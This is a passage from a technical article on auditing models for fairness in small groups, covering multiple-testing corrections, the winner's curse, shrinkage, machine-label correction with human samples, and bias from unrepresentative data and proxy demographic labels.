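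The flags are based on p-values calculated as if measured rates followed a normal curve, which is a poor assumption in a group with two or three events. An auditor with very small groups can use exact binomial p-values in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. The published proof covers separate groups, and also overlapping groups if the metric is a yes-or-no outcome, such as selection.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the unscaled bootstrap with empirical likelihood, the method behind the tolerance test in the second section. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 records and up to ten groups, the bootstrap's 95% regions contained the true disparities 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 94% to 95% for empirical likelihood. The bootstrap may do better in a hiring audit, because the simulations used squared prediction error, which is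 much more skewed than a selection rate. The paper also proposes a "certificate of fairness" for any model whose data are consistent with zero disparity, so a model can receive one merely because the sample is small. Cherian and Candès's certificates are safer because they avoid this problem.

### The winner's curse for the worst group

An auditor who looks at all ten groups and reports the worst faces the winner's curse, in which a result is exaggerated because it was chosen for being extreme. If the ten true rates are all 50%, the reported group's measured rate will be about 12 points too low on average, and its ordinary 95% interval will contain the true rate only about 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰). *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in league tables, where estimates are too low for low-ranked units and too high for high-ranked ones.

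*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the term "winner's curse" covers several different goals. An auditor might want to know the true rate of the group with the lowest measured rate, or the lowest true rate of any group. Suppose one of ten groups has a true rate of 35% and the rest have 50%. The lowest measured rate averages about 33%, only 2 points below the lowest true rate. But the group with the lowest measured rate is often not the one with the 35% true rate, so its true rate averages about 40%, 7 points above the measured rate. A report that names a group should correct for the 7-point error.

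Sample splitting is the simplest remedy. The auditor uses half of the data to choose the worst group and the other half to estimate its rate, so the noise that affected the choice doesn't affect the estimate. In small groups, though, splitting makes both the choice and the estimate much less reliable. With 20 people in each half, the standard error rises from 7.9 to 11.2 points, and the chance of picking out the group with a true rate of 35% falls from about 65% to 45%. If the employer can wait, the auditor can avoid both problems by choosing the group with all of this year's data and estimating its rate from next year's applicants.

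Simultaneous intervals solve the problem without splitting the data. As Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, if all the intervals are correct at once, then the interval for the worst group is correct too, however the auditor chose it. An auditor who publishes simultaneous intervals for every group can name the worst one with no further adjustment. Suppose the group with 16 selections out of 40 had the lowest selection rate of ten groups. Its Wilson interval is 21.7% to 61.6% with a Bonferroni correction, compared with 26.3% to 55.4% without one.

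### Narrower intervals for the worst group

A simultaneous interval can be wider than necessary because it also protects against choices the auditor was unlikely to make. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) developed two alternatives in *Inference on Winners*. Both assume that each estimate is normally distributed with a known standard error.

Because the chosen group had the lowest measured rate, the conditional interval uses a normal curve cut off at the next lowest group's measured rate. The interval contains every true rate for which the chosen group's measured rate would not be unusual under this shortened curve. If the screener selected 16 people in the lowest group and 24 in the next lowest, the upper limit is about 56%, almost the same as the Wald interval's 55%. If it selected 17 in the next lowest group, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%. In that case, the lowest group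 might have had the lowest measured rate by chance, and the data barely limit how high its true rate could be.

The hybrid interval prevents this. To build it, the auditor first calculates a simultaneous interval with a 0.5% error risk, then applies the conditional method within that interval, using the remaining risk. In the example, the upper limit cannot exceed about 67%. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval unless the auditor needs a guarantee for each possible winner.

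The researchers tested the methods on a US trial of job training at 13 sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, while the results elsewhere were small. A later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites found an average loss of $1,135. The winner's curse was a plausible explanation for the difference, because in simulations based on the original trial, the ordinary 95% interval for the best site contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But correcting the actual result hardly changed it, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites. The curse is worst when several groups are close together.

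Their second example shows that the corrections can make intervals much wider when the top estimates are close together. The researchers selected the neighbourhoods with the best estimated economic prospects for poor children in each of 50 US urban areas. The average width of the interval for the chosen neighbourhoods was 1.13 percentile points with the ordinary method, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method.

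Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction concentrates the error risk on the groups that could plausibly have come out worst. It corrects fully when all the groups are close, and its interval approaches the ordinary one when one group stands out. Unlike the conditional method, it doesn't require normally distributed estimates or a known relationship between the groups' errors. An earlier method of theirs also concentrated on the plausibly worst groups, but *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) found that it gave wider intervals on average than the hybrid method in every setting tested.

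With groups of 40 or fewer, Bonferroni-corrected Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually the safest choice. They need no normal curve, remain valid when groups overlap, and cover every group in the audit. (Shrinkage, which the next section explains, also reduces the exaggeration, but it relies on assumptions about how the true rates vary.)

### Groups found by searching the data

The curse is stronger when the auditor searches through many combinations of attributes than when they compare ten groups fixed in advance. Medical researchers face the same problem when they search a trial for patients whom a drug harms. León and Anderson (2026) address this problem in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*. They measure harm by the hazard ratio, the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it.

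In one set of simulated trials, the treatment had no effect on one subgroup (a hazard ratio of 1) and benefited everyone else. Three methods of searching for a harmed subgroup produced uncorrected hazard ratios that were 57% to 63% too high on average. In another simulation, the treatment benefited the subgroup (a hazard ratio of 0.75), but one method's average estimate was 1.59, which would make a helpful treatment look dangerous.

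The correction repeats the search on noisy copies of the results. For each copy, the researchers add realistic random errors to the estimates for all the candidate subgroups, with correlated errors for overlapping subgroups, and apply the same selection rule again. The error added to the subgroup that now comes out worst usually makes it look more harmful. The researchers average this error over thousands of copies to estimate how much the original search exaggerated the harm, then subtract it. In the no-effect simulation, the corrected hazard ratios were within 10% of the truth for all three search methods.

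An auditor using this method has to keep a list of every group the search considered, including those that looked fine. The report must also use the same measure that ranked the groups. If the auditor ranked groups by impact ratio and then reported the worst group's false positive rate, the correction would be wrong. León and Anderson's guarantee also requires a list of candidates that does not depend on the outcomes, so a search that creates new groups as it goes has a weaker guarantee.

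The correction reduces the exaggeration in the reported harm, but not the number of false alarms. In the simulation with no true harm, the three methods declared a harmed subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of trials. An auditor who searches for groups therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms, and should treat any finding as a reason to collect new data on that group.

### What the corrections cost small groups

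Every correction makes a real violation harder to detect, most of all in groups whose samples were already too small. The table shows the chance of certifying a violation in one group of 40 when the audit covers ten groups of that size and the screener selects half the people in the other nine. With sample splitting, the auditor tests only the group that came out lowest in the first half of the data.

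| Method | True rate of 35% | True rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12% | 84% |
| Bonferroni | 1% | 44% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 1% | 44% |
| Sample splitting | 2% | 36% |

Every correction misses the group with a true rate of 20% more than half the time, even though its impact ratio of 0.40 is half the tolerance. Benjamini–Hochberg does no better than Bonferroni here because only one group is in violation. If all ten groups had a true rate of 20%, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag each of them about 82% of the time.

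In still smaller groups, a correction can make detection impossible. A screener exactly at the tolerance rejects everyone in a group of 10 with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If there is only one group, rejecting all ten people counts as a violation because 0.6% is below the 5% threshold. With ten groups, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.5%, so the screener could reject all ten people in a group and still pass.

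If more people exist, the auditor can offset the power lost to the correction by sampling them. To detect a true rate of 35% when equal treatment would mean 50%, the equality test needs about 85 people in an audit of one group, 145 per group in an audit of ten, and 200 per group in an audit of 80. When no more people are available, the auditor can limit the loss by testing fewer groups, each chosen in advance because of a specific concern.

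The auditor can also divide the 5% unequally, as long as they fix the division beforehand. Giving half of it to one group of 40 raises the chance of detecting a true rate of 20% in that group from 44% to 73%. Each of the other nine groups then gets 0.28% instead of 0.5%. Because counts are whole numbers, the screener still fails in those groups at 7 selections or fewer, so in this case the test is no weaker for them.

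## Borrowing information from other groups and cheaper labels

When there are no more people in a group to sample, the auditor can still use the model's results for other groups and cases from the same group that no human has labelled. Both can make an estimate more precise, but they add assumptions that the auditor can barely test with results for 40 people.

### Shrinkage as a weighted average

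Suppose the screener's true selection rates across many groups average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With no data on the small group, the auditor would guess 50%. The group's own data give 40%. Shrinkage averages the two figures, with a weight w on the group's own data:

shrunk estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × average rate

To find the best weight, let σ² be the sampling variance of the measured rate and τ² the variance of the true rates between groups. Sampling noise adds w²σ² to the average squared error. The group's true distance from the average adds (1 − w)²τ², because the estimate ignores a share 1 − w of that distance. The total is smallest when

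w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

For the screener, τ² is 0.05², or 0.0025, and σ² is 0.006, so w is 0.0025/0.0085, or about 0.29. The shrunk estimate is 0.29 × 40% + 0.71 × 50%, or about 47%. A group of 400 with the same measured rate would get a weight of 0.81 and an estimate of 42%, because its own data are more reliable.

At the best weight, the average squared error is wσ² instead of σ², so a typical error falls from 7.7 percentage points to 4.2. Without shrinkage, that reduction would take more than three times as many people. Shrinkage also counters the winner's curse, because it pulls the most extreme estimates furthest towards the average.

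In practice the auditor has to estimate the average and τ from the groups themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. Cochran's correction from the previous section gives τ². A full hierarchical model also puts a prior on the average and on τ, so its intervals account for the uncertainty in both. This matters when there are only a few groups. The screener's estimate would be 49% if τ were 2 points and 44% if τ were 10 points.

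### How shrinkage can hide one badly treated group

Shrinkage reduces the error averaged over all groups, but increases it for groups far from the average. In this example, the shrunk estimate has a larger typical error than the measured rate for any group whose true rate is more than about 10.5 points from 50%. If the true rates follow a normal curve, 96% of groups are within that range, and shrinkage makes their estimates more accurate. The low-rate groups whose estimates get worse are those with true rates below 39.5%, which are almost exactly the groups that fail the 40% pass mark.

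Suppose a group of 40 has a true rate of 35%, and the pass mark is 40%. The group's measured rate is correct on average and falls below the pass mark in 69% of samples. With a weight of 0.29 on the measured rate, the shrunk estimate averages about 46%. It falls below the pass mark only if the screener selects six people or fewer, which happens in 0.4% of samples. An auditor who published only shrunk estimates would almost never report this group as below the pass mark.

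The problem is worse when the other groups are all alike, because their similarity counts as evidence that the remaining group is like them too. If 39 groups have a true rate of 50% and one has 35%, the true variance between groups is so small that the weight on each group's own data drops to about 0.08. The badly treated group's estimate then averages about 48%.

### Predicting a group from its attributes

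Shrinking every group's rate towards one average ignores what the auditor knows about the group's members. Suppose the screener selects 50% of applicants overall, but the rate is 4 points lower for women and 8 points lower for people over 55. Adding the two effects gives a starting guess of 38% for women over 55. If 40 such women had a measured rate of 40%, giving that measurement the same weight of 0.29 would produce an estimate of 39%, compared with 47% when shrinking towards the overall rate.

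Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, turn this idea into a regression. A group's predicted rate is a constant plus an effect for each of its attributes, an effect for its exact combination of attributes, and effects for other facts, such as its members' average number of earlier hospital visits. There are more effects than groups, so the data alone cannot determine them. The method therefore chooses the effects that minimize

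sum over groups of (predicted rate − measured rate)²/σ² + λ × sum of the sizes of the effects

The predictions equal the measured rates when λ is zero, while a very large λ removes all effects, so every group gets the same predicted rate. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the regression to nine tenths of the data, checking it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth.

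They tested the method on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. From nearly 74,000 admissions they repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex. One sample had 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and only six Hispanic women over 80. Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods had much smaller errors than the rates measured directly in each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three had similar errors, though structured regression tended to do best in the small groups. It also gave confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, with about the right coverage. An earlier Bayesian method, model-based metrics, gave still narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

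An auditor can also use the regression to test whether an intersectional group fares worse than its separate attributes would predict. The auditor fits one model with only the separate effects and another that adds their combinations, then tests whether the second fits significantly better. Herlihy and colleagues did this for five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of Black and White speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found evidence of a combined effect of race and sex beyond the separate effects. But the recordings came from only 105 people, and when they used one average per speaker, that evidence disappeared, while the separate effects remained.

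That negative result does not justify dropping the combined effects. If the screener disadvantages only women over 55, a regression that includes age and sex as separate attributes predicts too high a rate for them. *Size-adaptive* tests and simple intervals do not have this weakness because they use only the group's own data.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) uses empirical Bayes to average each group's measured rate with a regression prediction. This average was consistently more precise than either estimate alone, and in large groups it matched the measured rate.

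### Sharing results between users of one model

A small group at one employer may be larger across all the employers that use the same screener. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends shrinkage to this case. Each client of a model developer shares only its group averages and sizes, not its records. For each client, SureMap shrinks each group's rate towards a value it sets using the other clients' results.

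Like structured regression, SureMap adds up effects for a group's separate attributes and for their combination. It gives each type of effect its own variance, so if age matters a lot and sex hardly at all, groups of the same age influence each other's estimates more than groups of the same sex. It chooses these variances by minimizing Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the average squared error from the measured rates and their sampling variances. The auditor doesn't need to set aside data for tuning.

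On the diabetes data and a language model's income predictions, SureMap with a single client was more accurate than the measured rates, the overall average, a James–Stein shrinkage estimator and structured regression. On speech recognition, it was about as accurate as James–Stein. To test SureMap with several clients, the researchers trained an income model on Californian census data and treated 50 other US states and territories as the clients. When each client had a tenth of its data, SureMap typically halved the error of the measured rates, and it reduced the error for all but two clients. In a speech-recognition test with 20 artificial clients, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every client. SureMap needed only two clients to improve on the single-client methods, whereas on the speech data the other multi-client methods needed at least five.

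These results provide little evidence about the very smallest groups, because the researchers used all the available data to establish the true rates and left out groups with fewer than 40 cases in that data. They warn that shrinkage biases the results towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is. A hiring vendor has particular reason to be careful, because its clients screen for different jobs.

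### Error rates with only a few errors

Error rates are already hard to measure in a small group, and in medicine, treatment can also distort them. If a model flags a patient as high-risk and the resulting treatment prevents the harm, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the record. A counterfactual error rate avoids this by using the outcome the patient would have had without treatment. Among patients who would have come to harm without treatment, the counterfactual false negative rate is the share the model rated low-risk.

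The usual estimate for a group uses only its untreated patients who came to harm. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, rewrite the rate so that most of the information comes from everyone:

group's false negative rate = overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed patients / group's share of all patients who would come to harm)

For example, suppose the model misses 30% of such patients overall. If a group makes up 4% of the patients who would come to harm but 6% of those the model misses, its false negative rate is 30% × 6/4, or 45%. The researchers estimate the two shares with regressions on all patients' medical records. They can also learn how medical history relates to group membership from outside records that contain no predictions or outcomes. The method assumes that, after accounting for the recorded medical facts, group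 membership gives no further information about a patient's untreated outcome. This assumption could fail if a group has worse access to care in ways the records omit, although the method still performed well in simulations that violated it.

They applied it to a model that helped a US health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a specialist hospital. The 3,649 patients were 74% White, 14% Black, 6% Hispanic, 4% Asian and 1.5% American Indian or Alaska Native. For Black patients, who had only 11 false negatives, the new method gave a much narrower interval than the old one. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the old method estimated a false negative rate of 100% and gave no interval. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%.

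Wastvedt and colleagues say that groups can still be too small for their method, but they give no minimum size because it depends on how informative the medical records are. Eleven false negatives were enough in one dataset, but that doesn't make 11 a suitable cut-off for other audits. The method weights outside records by how well they predict group membership among the audited patients. In this case the weight was 0.4%, so the outside records barely helped.

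### Adding cases without labels

Often the group has plenty of cases but few labels. A hospital may have a model's predictions for thousands of patients, while doctors have confirmed the diagnosis for only a few hundred. The unlabeled cases can improve estimates of error rates, but not of the screener's selection rate, since the auditor already knows the decision for all 40 people.

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, use the model's scores to fill in missing labels. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the people it scores at 0.7 are positive, so each of them counts as 0.7 of a positive case. Many models are not well calibrated, so the method first uses the labelled cases to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Each group has its own curve, but a hierarchical model pulls the curves towards each other. The interval for the fairness gap comes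 from many plausible sets of curves, as in the Dirichlet–multinomial method.

The researchers tested this on six datasets by hiding most of the labels. With 10 labelled people from the Adult income data, estimates of a neural network's accuracy gap between racial groups were off by 16.5 points on average when they used the labelled cases alone. Adding the unlabelled cases reduced the error to 3.9 points. With 200 labels from the COMPAS data, adding unlabelled cases reduced the average error in the estimated true positive rate gap between men and women from 10.0 points to 1.9.

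However, Ji and colleagues found that their intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew. Their curve has only three adjustable numbers per group, and if the true relationship has another shape, more labels narrow the interval around the wrong value. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) simulated a case where the scores worked differently for different kinds of people. The 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000. The method also greatly underestimated the gap.

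Gao and Gronsbell's alternative, Infairness, fits a separate and more flexible regression within each group. It always includes the model's score and decision among the predictors, which keeps the estimated gap correct in large samples even if the regression has the wrong shape. They applied it to a model that detects depression from hospital notes, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. It reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5% compared with using the labelled patients alone. In a simulation with 100 labels and about 40 people in the smallest group, the coverage of its confidence intervals fell below 95%, but no further than with the other methods.

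### Correcting machine labels

Instead of relying on the audited model's scores, the auditor can have a second model label every case. This is common for chatbots, where human graders are expensive and a language model can grade thousands of answers. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the machine's average error:

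corrected rate = average machine label over N cases + average of (human label − machine label) over n other cases

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the PPI formula since the 1970s. The formula is unbiased no matter how poor the machine labels are, because its second term estimates their average error and removes it.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice to people who write in a certain dialect. Humans grade 200 answers and find that 30 (15%) are bad. A machine grader flags 24 of the same 200, because it misses 10 bad answers and wrongly flags 4 good ones. The correction is therefore (10 − 4)/200, or +3 percentage points. If the machine flags 13% of another 4,000 answers to the same group, the corrected rate is 16%.

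The variance has one part for each term:

variance = (variance of the human–machine difference)/n + (variance of the machine labels)/N

The two graders disagree on 14 of 200 answers, so the variance of the difference is 0.07 − 0.03², or 0.069. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same calculation in terms of the grader's error rates. The standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone, so the machine labels are worth about 140 extra human ones. More machine labels would hardly help, since the 200 human labels account for over 90% of the remaining variance. (A later section explains how grader errors affect very low harm rates.)

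### Correcting within the group

The auditor must calculate each group's correction from that group's own cases. Suppose the machine grader understates the rate of bad advice by 1 point for the reference group and by 7 points for the dialect group. A single correction calculated from all the human labels adds the same amount to both rates, so the gap between them is still wrong by 6 points. Mozer proves this for comparisons between two arms of an experiment, and points out that more labels do not reduce the error.

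A grader's error rate does not always differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a language model's labels with those of individual people in three datasets. In one, the model disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. In the other two, its error rates were fairly similar across groups. None of 21 tests for a difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction. But a nonsignificant result is weak evidence of equal error when a group is small, so it does not justify using the same correction for grader error in every group.

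A correction within a group requires human labels from that group. If the dialect group had only 40 human labels, with the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would be 4.2 points. That is lower than the 5.6 points from human labels alone, but much higher than the 1.9 points with 200 labels.

A popular refinement, PPI++, multiplies the machine labels by a factor estimated from the human labels, so that useless machine labels count for little. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that with few human labels, the error in estimating this factor can outweigh the benefit. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between human and machine labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.16 with 40 labels and 0.35 with 10. On real protein data with 20 labels, the usual version's 95% intervals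 contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the correlation was 0.81. Arawjo's software does not report statistics from machine graders when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, address this problem by estimating the factor from all groups together and calculating the correction within each group. A shared factor that suits one group poorly makes that group's estimate less precise, but a shared correction would make the estimate wrong.

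Kawano and colleagues then shrink the corrected rates towards a regression prediction, using the weighted average from the earlier sections. Li and Ignatiadis (2025) had already combined the two steps in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, which shrinks each corrected average towards the machine's predictions. Correcting first is useful because a more precise rate needs less shrinkage. If machine labels cut a group's sampling variance from 0.006 to 0.0035, the weight on its own data rises from 0.29 to 0.42. Kawano and colleagues tested their method on a collection of benchmarks and on human ratings of chatbot conversations, where every true average was known. In both, it gave more accurate estimates and better intervals than the corrected rates alone, with coverage close to 95%.

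### Checking a pooled estimate

Cross-validation can show whether pooling reduces error overall. Kawano and colleagues developed a score that compares pooled and unpooled estimates using the same sample, and choosing between them with this score worked as well as using a separate validation sample. But like Stein's formula in SureMap, such a score can favour pooling even when pooling makes one group's estimate much worse.

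The auditor should therefore also check each group against the model that predicts it. The screener's measured rate for the small group is 10 points below the average. Under the model, such differences have a standard deviation of √(0.0025 + 0.006), or 9.2 points, so the group is only 1.1 standard deviations away, which is unremarkable. A group more than about two standard deviations away probably doesn't belong with the others, and the auditor should not pool it. This check is weak in small samples and would catch a group of 40 with a true rate of 35% only about 31% of the time.

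A second check is to vary the assumed standard deviation between groups. The table shows the results for the screener with 90% intervals, where the model complies if the whole interval is above 40%.

| Estimate | Selection rate | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpooled | 40% | 26.9% to 54.2% | Undecided |
| Pooled, 10 points between groups | 44% | 33.7% to 53.8% | Undecided |
| Pooled, 5 points between groups | 47% | 40.1% to 54.0% | Compliance |
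| Pooled, 2 points between groups | 49% | 46.2% to 52.6% | Compliance |

The screener selected the same 16 people in every row. The verdict changes only because the auditor assumes that the groups are more alike. A pooled estimate therefore should not be enough to certify compliance unless the auditor chose the pooling model beforehand and has good evidence for it. Pooled estimates are more useful for deciding where to collect data next.

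The auditor should publish the unpooled rate and its interval beside the pooled ones, along with the weight on the group's own data. A reader who sees an unpooled rate of 40%, a pooled rate of 47% and a weight of 0.29 can tell that the reassuring 47% comes mostly from other people's data. Later auditors also need the unpooled rates so they can average them across years. If the group's true rate is 35% and 40 of its members apply each year, the five-year average of the unpooled rates will be close to 35%, but that of the pooled estimates will still be about 46%.

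## Correcting for cases that do not represent the population

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove selection bias. Suppose the screener's true selection rate for the small group is 30%, below the 40% pass mark, but the audit covers only applicants who stated their ethnicity. These include 70% of the people the screener selects but only 45% of those it rejects. Out of 1,000 applicants from the group, the audit therefore covers 210 of the 300 selected and 315 of the 700 rejected, so the measured rate is 210/525, or 40%.

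| Records from the small group | 95% interval if the measured rate is 40% | Chance that an interval contains the true 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26.3% to 55.4% | 69% |
| 400 | 35.3% to 44.9% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 38.5% to 41.5% | under 0.1% |

When the records do not represent the population, an interval based on 40 of them is usually wide enough to include the true rate anyway, but one based on 4,000 is so narrow that it almost always excludes that rate.

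Large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 also failed to represent the population. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts. By May, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round overstated it by 14 points. An Ipsos panel with about 1,000 responses per round, which recruited people by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 points, while one with 2,700 had an average error of 14 points.

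Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for such errors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the results. ρ is the correlation between a person's result and whether that person is in the data, and it is close to zero in a random sample. In the screener example it is 0.23, so the error is 0.23 × 0.95 × 0.46, or 10 points. The researchers also calculate the size of the random sample that would have the same average squared error. For the screener, 40 records are equivalent to a random sample of 13 people, and 4,000 records are equivalent to one of only 21. The Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April 2021 were equivalent to a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

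### Which metrics go wrong

Suppose 12 of the 40 people in the small group are qualified, and the screener selects 8 of those 12 and 8 of the 28 unqualified people. The table shows what the auditor would measure with complete data and with three kinds of unrepresentative data. Positive predictive value is the share of selected people who are qualified.

| Data | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
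|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40% | 67% | 29% | 50% |
| Outcomes only for selected people | 40% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Qualified people twice as likely to enter | 46% | 67% | 29% | 67% |
| Selected people twice as likely to enter | 57% | 80% | 44% | 50% |

The second row shows selective labels, outcomes that the auditor sees only for people the system approved. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan, and an employer may learn who is qualified only by interviewing them. In such cases, every applicant known to be qualified was selected, so the measured true positive rate is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the measured gap in true positive rates is always zero, however large the true gap. Selective labels don't affect the selection rate, because calculating it requires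 no outcomes.

An auditor might fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. If that model recognizes only one of the four qualified people whom the screener rejected, the measured true positive rate is 8/9, or 89%, instead of 67%. Valdrighi and colleagues give the general relationship:

measured true positive rate = true rate × (1 − rε/q)

The group's rejection rate is r. The prediction error ε is the predicted share of qualified people among the rejected minus the true share, and q is the share of the whole group that counts as qualified once the predictions are filled in. In the example, r is 0.6, ε is −0.125 and q is 0.225. The formula includes r, so the same prediction error can distort two groups' rates by different amounts if the system rejects one group more often. A developer who trains a system to reduce the measured gap may also end up exploiting these errors without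 reducing the true gap.

In the last two rows of the table, some people are more likely than others to enter the data. When entry depends only on whether a person is qualified, error rates are correct because the auditor calculates them separately for qualified and unqualified people, but the selection rate is too high. If this happened only in the small group, the measured gap in selection rates would shrink from 10 points to 4, while the gap would grow if it happened only in the reference group. When entry depends only on group membership, as with deliberate oversampling, every rate within a group stays correct.

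### Missing and guessed group labels

Auditors often don't know who belongs to which group. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives two legal reasons. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting demographic data, and France doesn't collect racial statistics. Labels missing purely at random shrink the sample without adding bias, but if missingness depends on the decision or outcome, the result can be as misleading as in the opening example. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that missing labels can change both the disparity an audit reports and the remedy it recommends. It compares that effect with how much the audit's results vary between runs with complete labels.

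Many auditors use a proxy to estimate missing demographic labels. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), for example, uses a person's surname, address and US census data to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. A US regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. The case was controversial partly because the method seemed to exaggerate disparities.

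*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how this exaggeration arises. In its example, 100 people live in a rich neighbourhood, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and 100 live in a poor one with the proportions reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group will measure 100% and 0%, because this method counts approved members of group B as group A and rejected members of group A as group B.

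Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in both groups, according to the probabilities. This gives the correct 70% and 30%, but only because the lender treats the groups alike within each neighbourhood. Suppose it instead approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the poor one. The true gap is still 40 points, but assigning people to the majority group gives 58 points and weighting by probability gives 23. The researchers also found, in about 17 million US mortgage applications with the applicant's census tract as the proxy, that assigning people to the majority group overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them.

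Assigned labels can also make a gap look too small. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that in regressions, guessed race shrinks estimated disparities towards the majority group, even when the guesses are highly accurate overall. Small groups are especially at risk. Suppose a group makes up 2% of applicants, and a proxy correctly labels 90% of its members and 98% of everyone else. The proxy labels about 98% of all applicants correctly, but more than half of those it assigns to the group don't belong to it. If the true selection rates are 35% for the group and 50% for everyone else, and the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to selection, the measured rate for the group is about 43%, so the screener would pass the 40% mark when it should fail.

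### How far a guessed label could mislead

Chen and colleagues' weighted method was for rates such as approvals. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, extend the analysis to error rates. In large samples, the weighted estimate of a group's false negative rate minus the true rate is

[F(1 − W)ε − W(1 − F)ε′]/s

F is the false negative rate for all patients, W is the weighted estimate for the group, and s is the group's true share of the patients who have the condition. The two sensitivity parameters are average errors in the group probabilities, ε among patients the model misses and ε′ among patients it catches. The auditor can't calculate them without the true labels, and so tries a range of values for both.

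Errors in the proxy bias the estimate much more when they are related to the model's errors. Suppose the model misses 30% of patients overall, the weighted estimate of the group's miss rate is 40%, and the group makes up 10% of patients with the condition. If the proxy overstates the probability of group membership by 1 percentage point among both missed and caught patients, the estimate is 1 point too low. If it overstates the probability by 1 point among missed patients and understates it by 1 point among caught patients, the estimate is 4.6 points too high.

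The researchers applied the method to their own version of SCORE, a tool that helps doctors choose women for osteoporosis testing. They used 100,000 records from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and reported results for four racial and ethnic groups. When they assumed that the proxy's errors were unrelated to the model's, some differences in false positive rates remained even with large proxy errors. The plausible ranges for all four groups overlapped when they assumed that the two sets of errors were perfectly correlated and that the error in each group's share was 20%, which they consider extremely high.

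Wastvedt and colleagues expect sampling error to outweigh this bias in small groups, as it did in most of their simulations. But the simulated group made up about 47% of the population, and proxies tend to be least accurate for small groups. BISG's AUC is at least 0.93 for the four largest US groups but only 0.61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people (random guessing would score 0.5). So an auditor should try a wider range of proxy errors for a smaller group.

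### Weighting by the chance of entry

An auditor who knows each person's chance of entering the data can correct for differences in those chances with inverse-probability weighting. Each case gets a weight of 1 divided by that chance, so someone with a one-in-five chance gets a weight of 5 and stands for five people.

weighted rate = sum of (weight × result)/sum of weights

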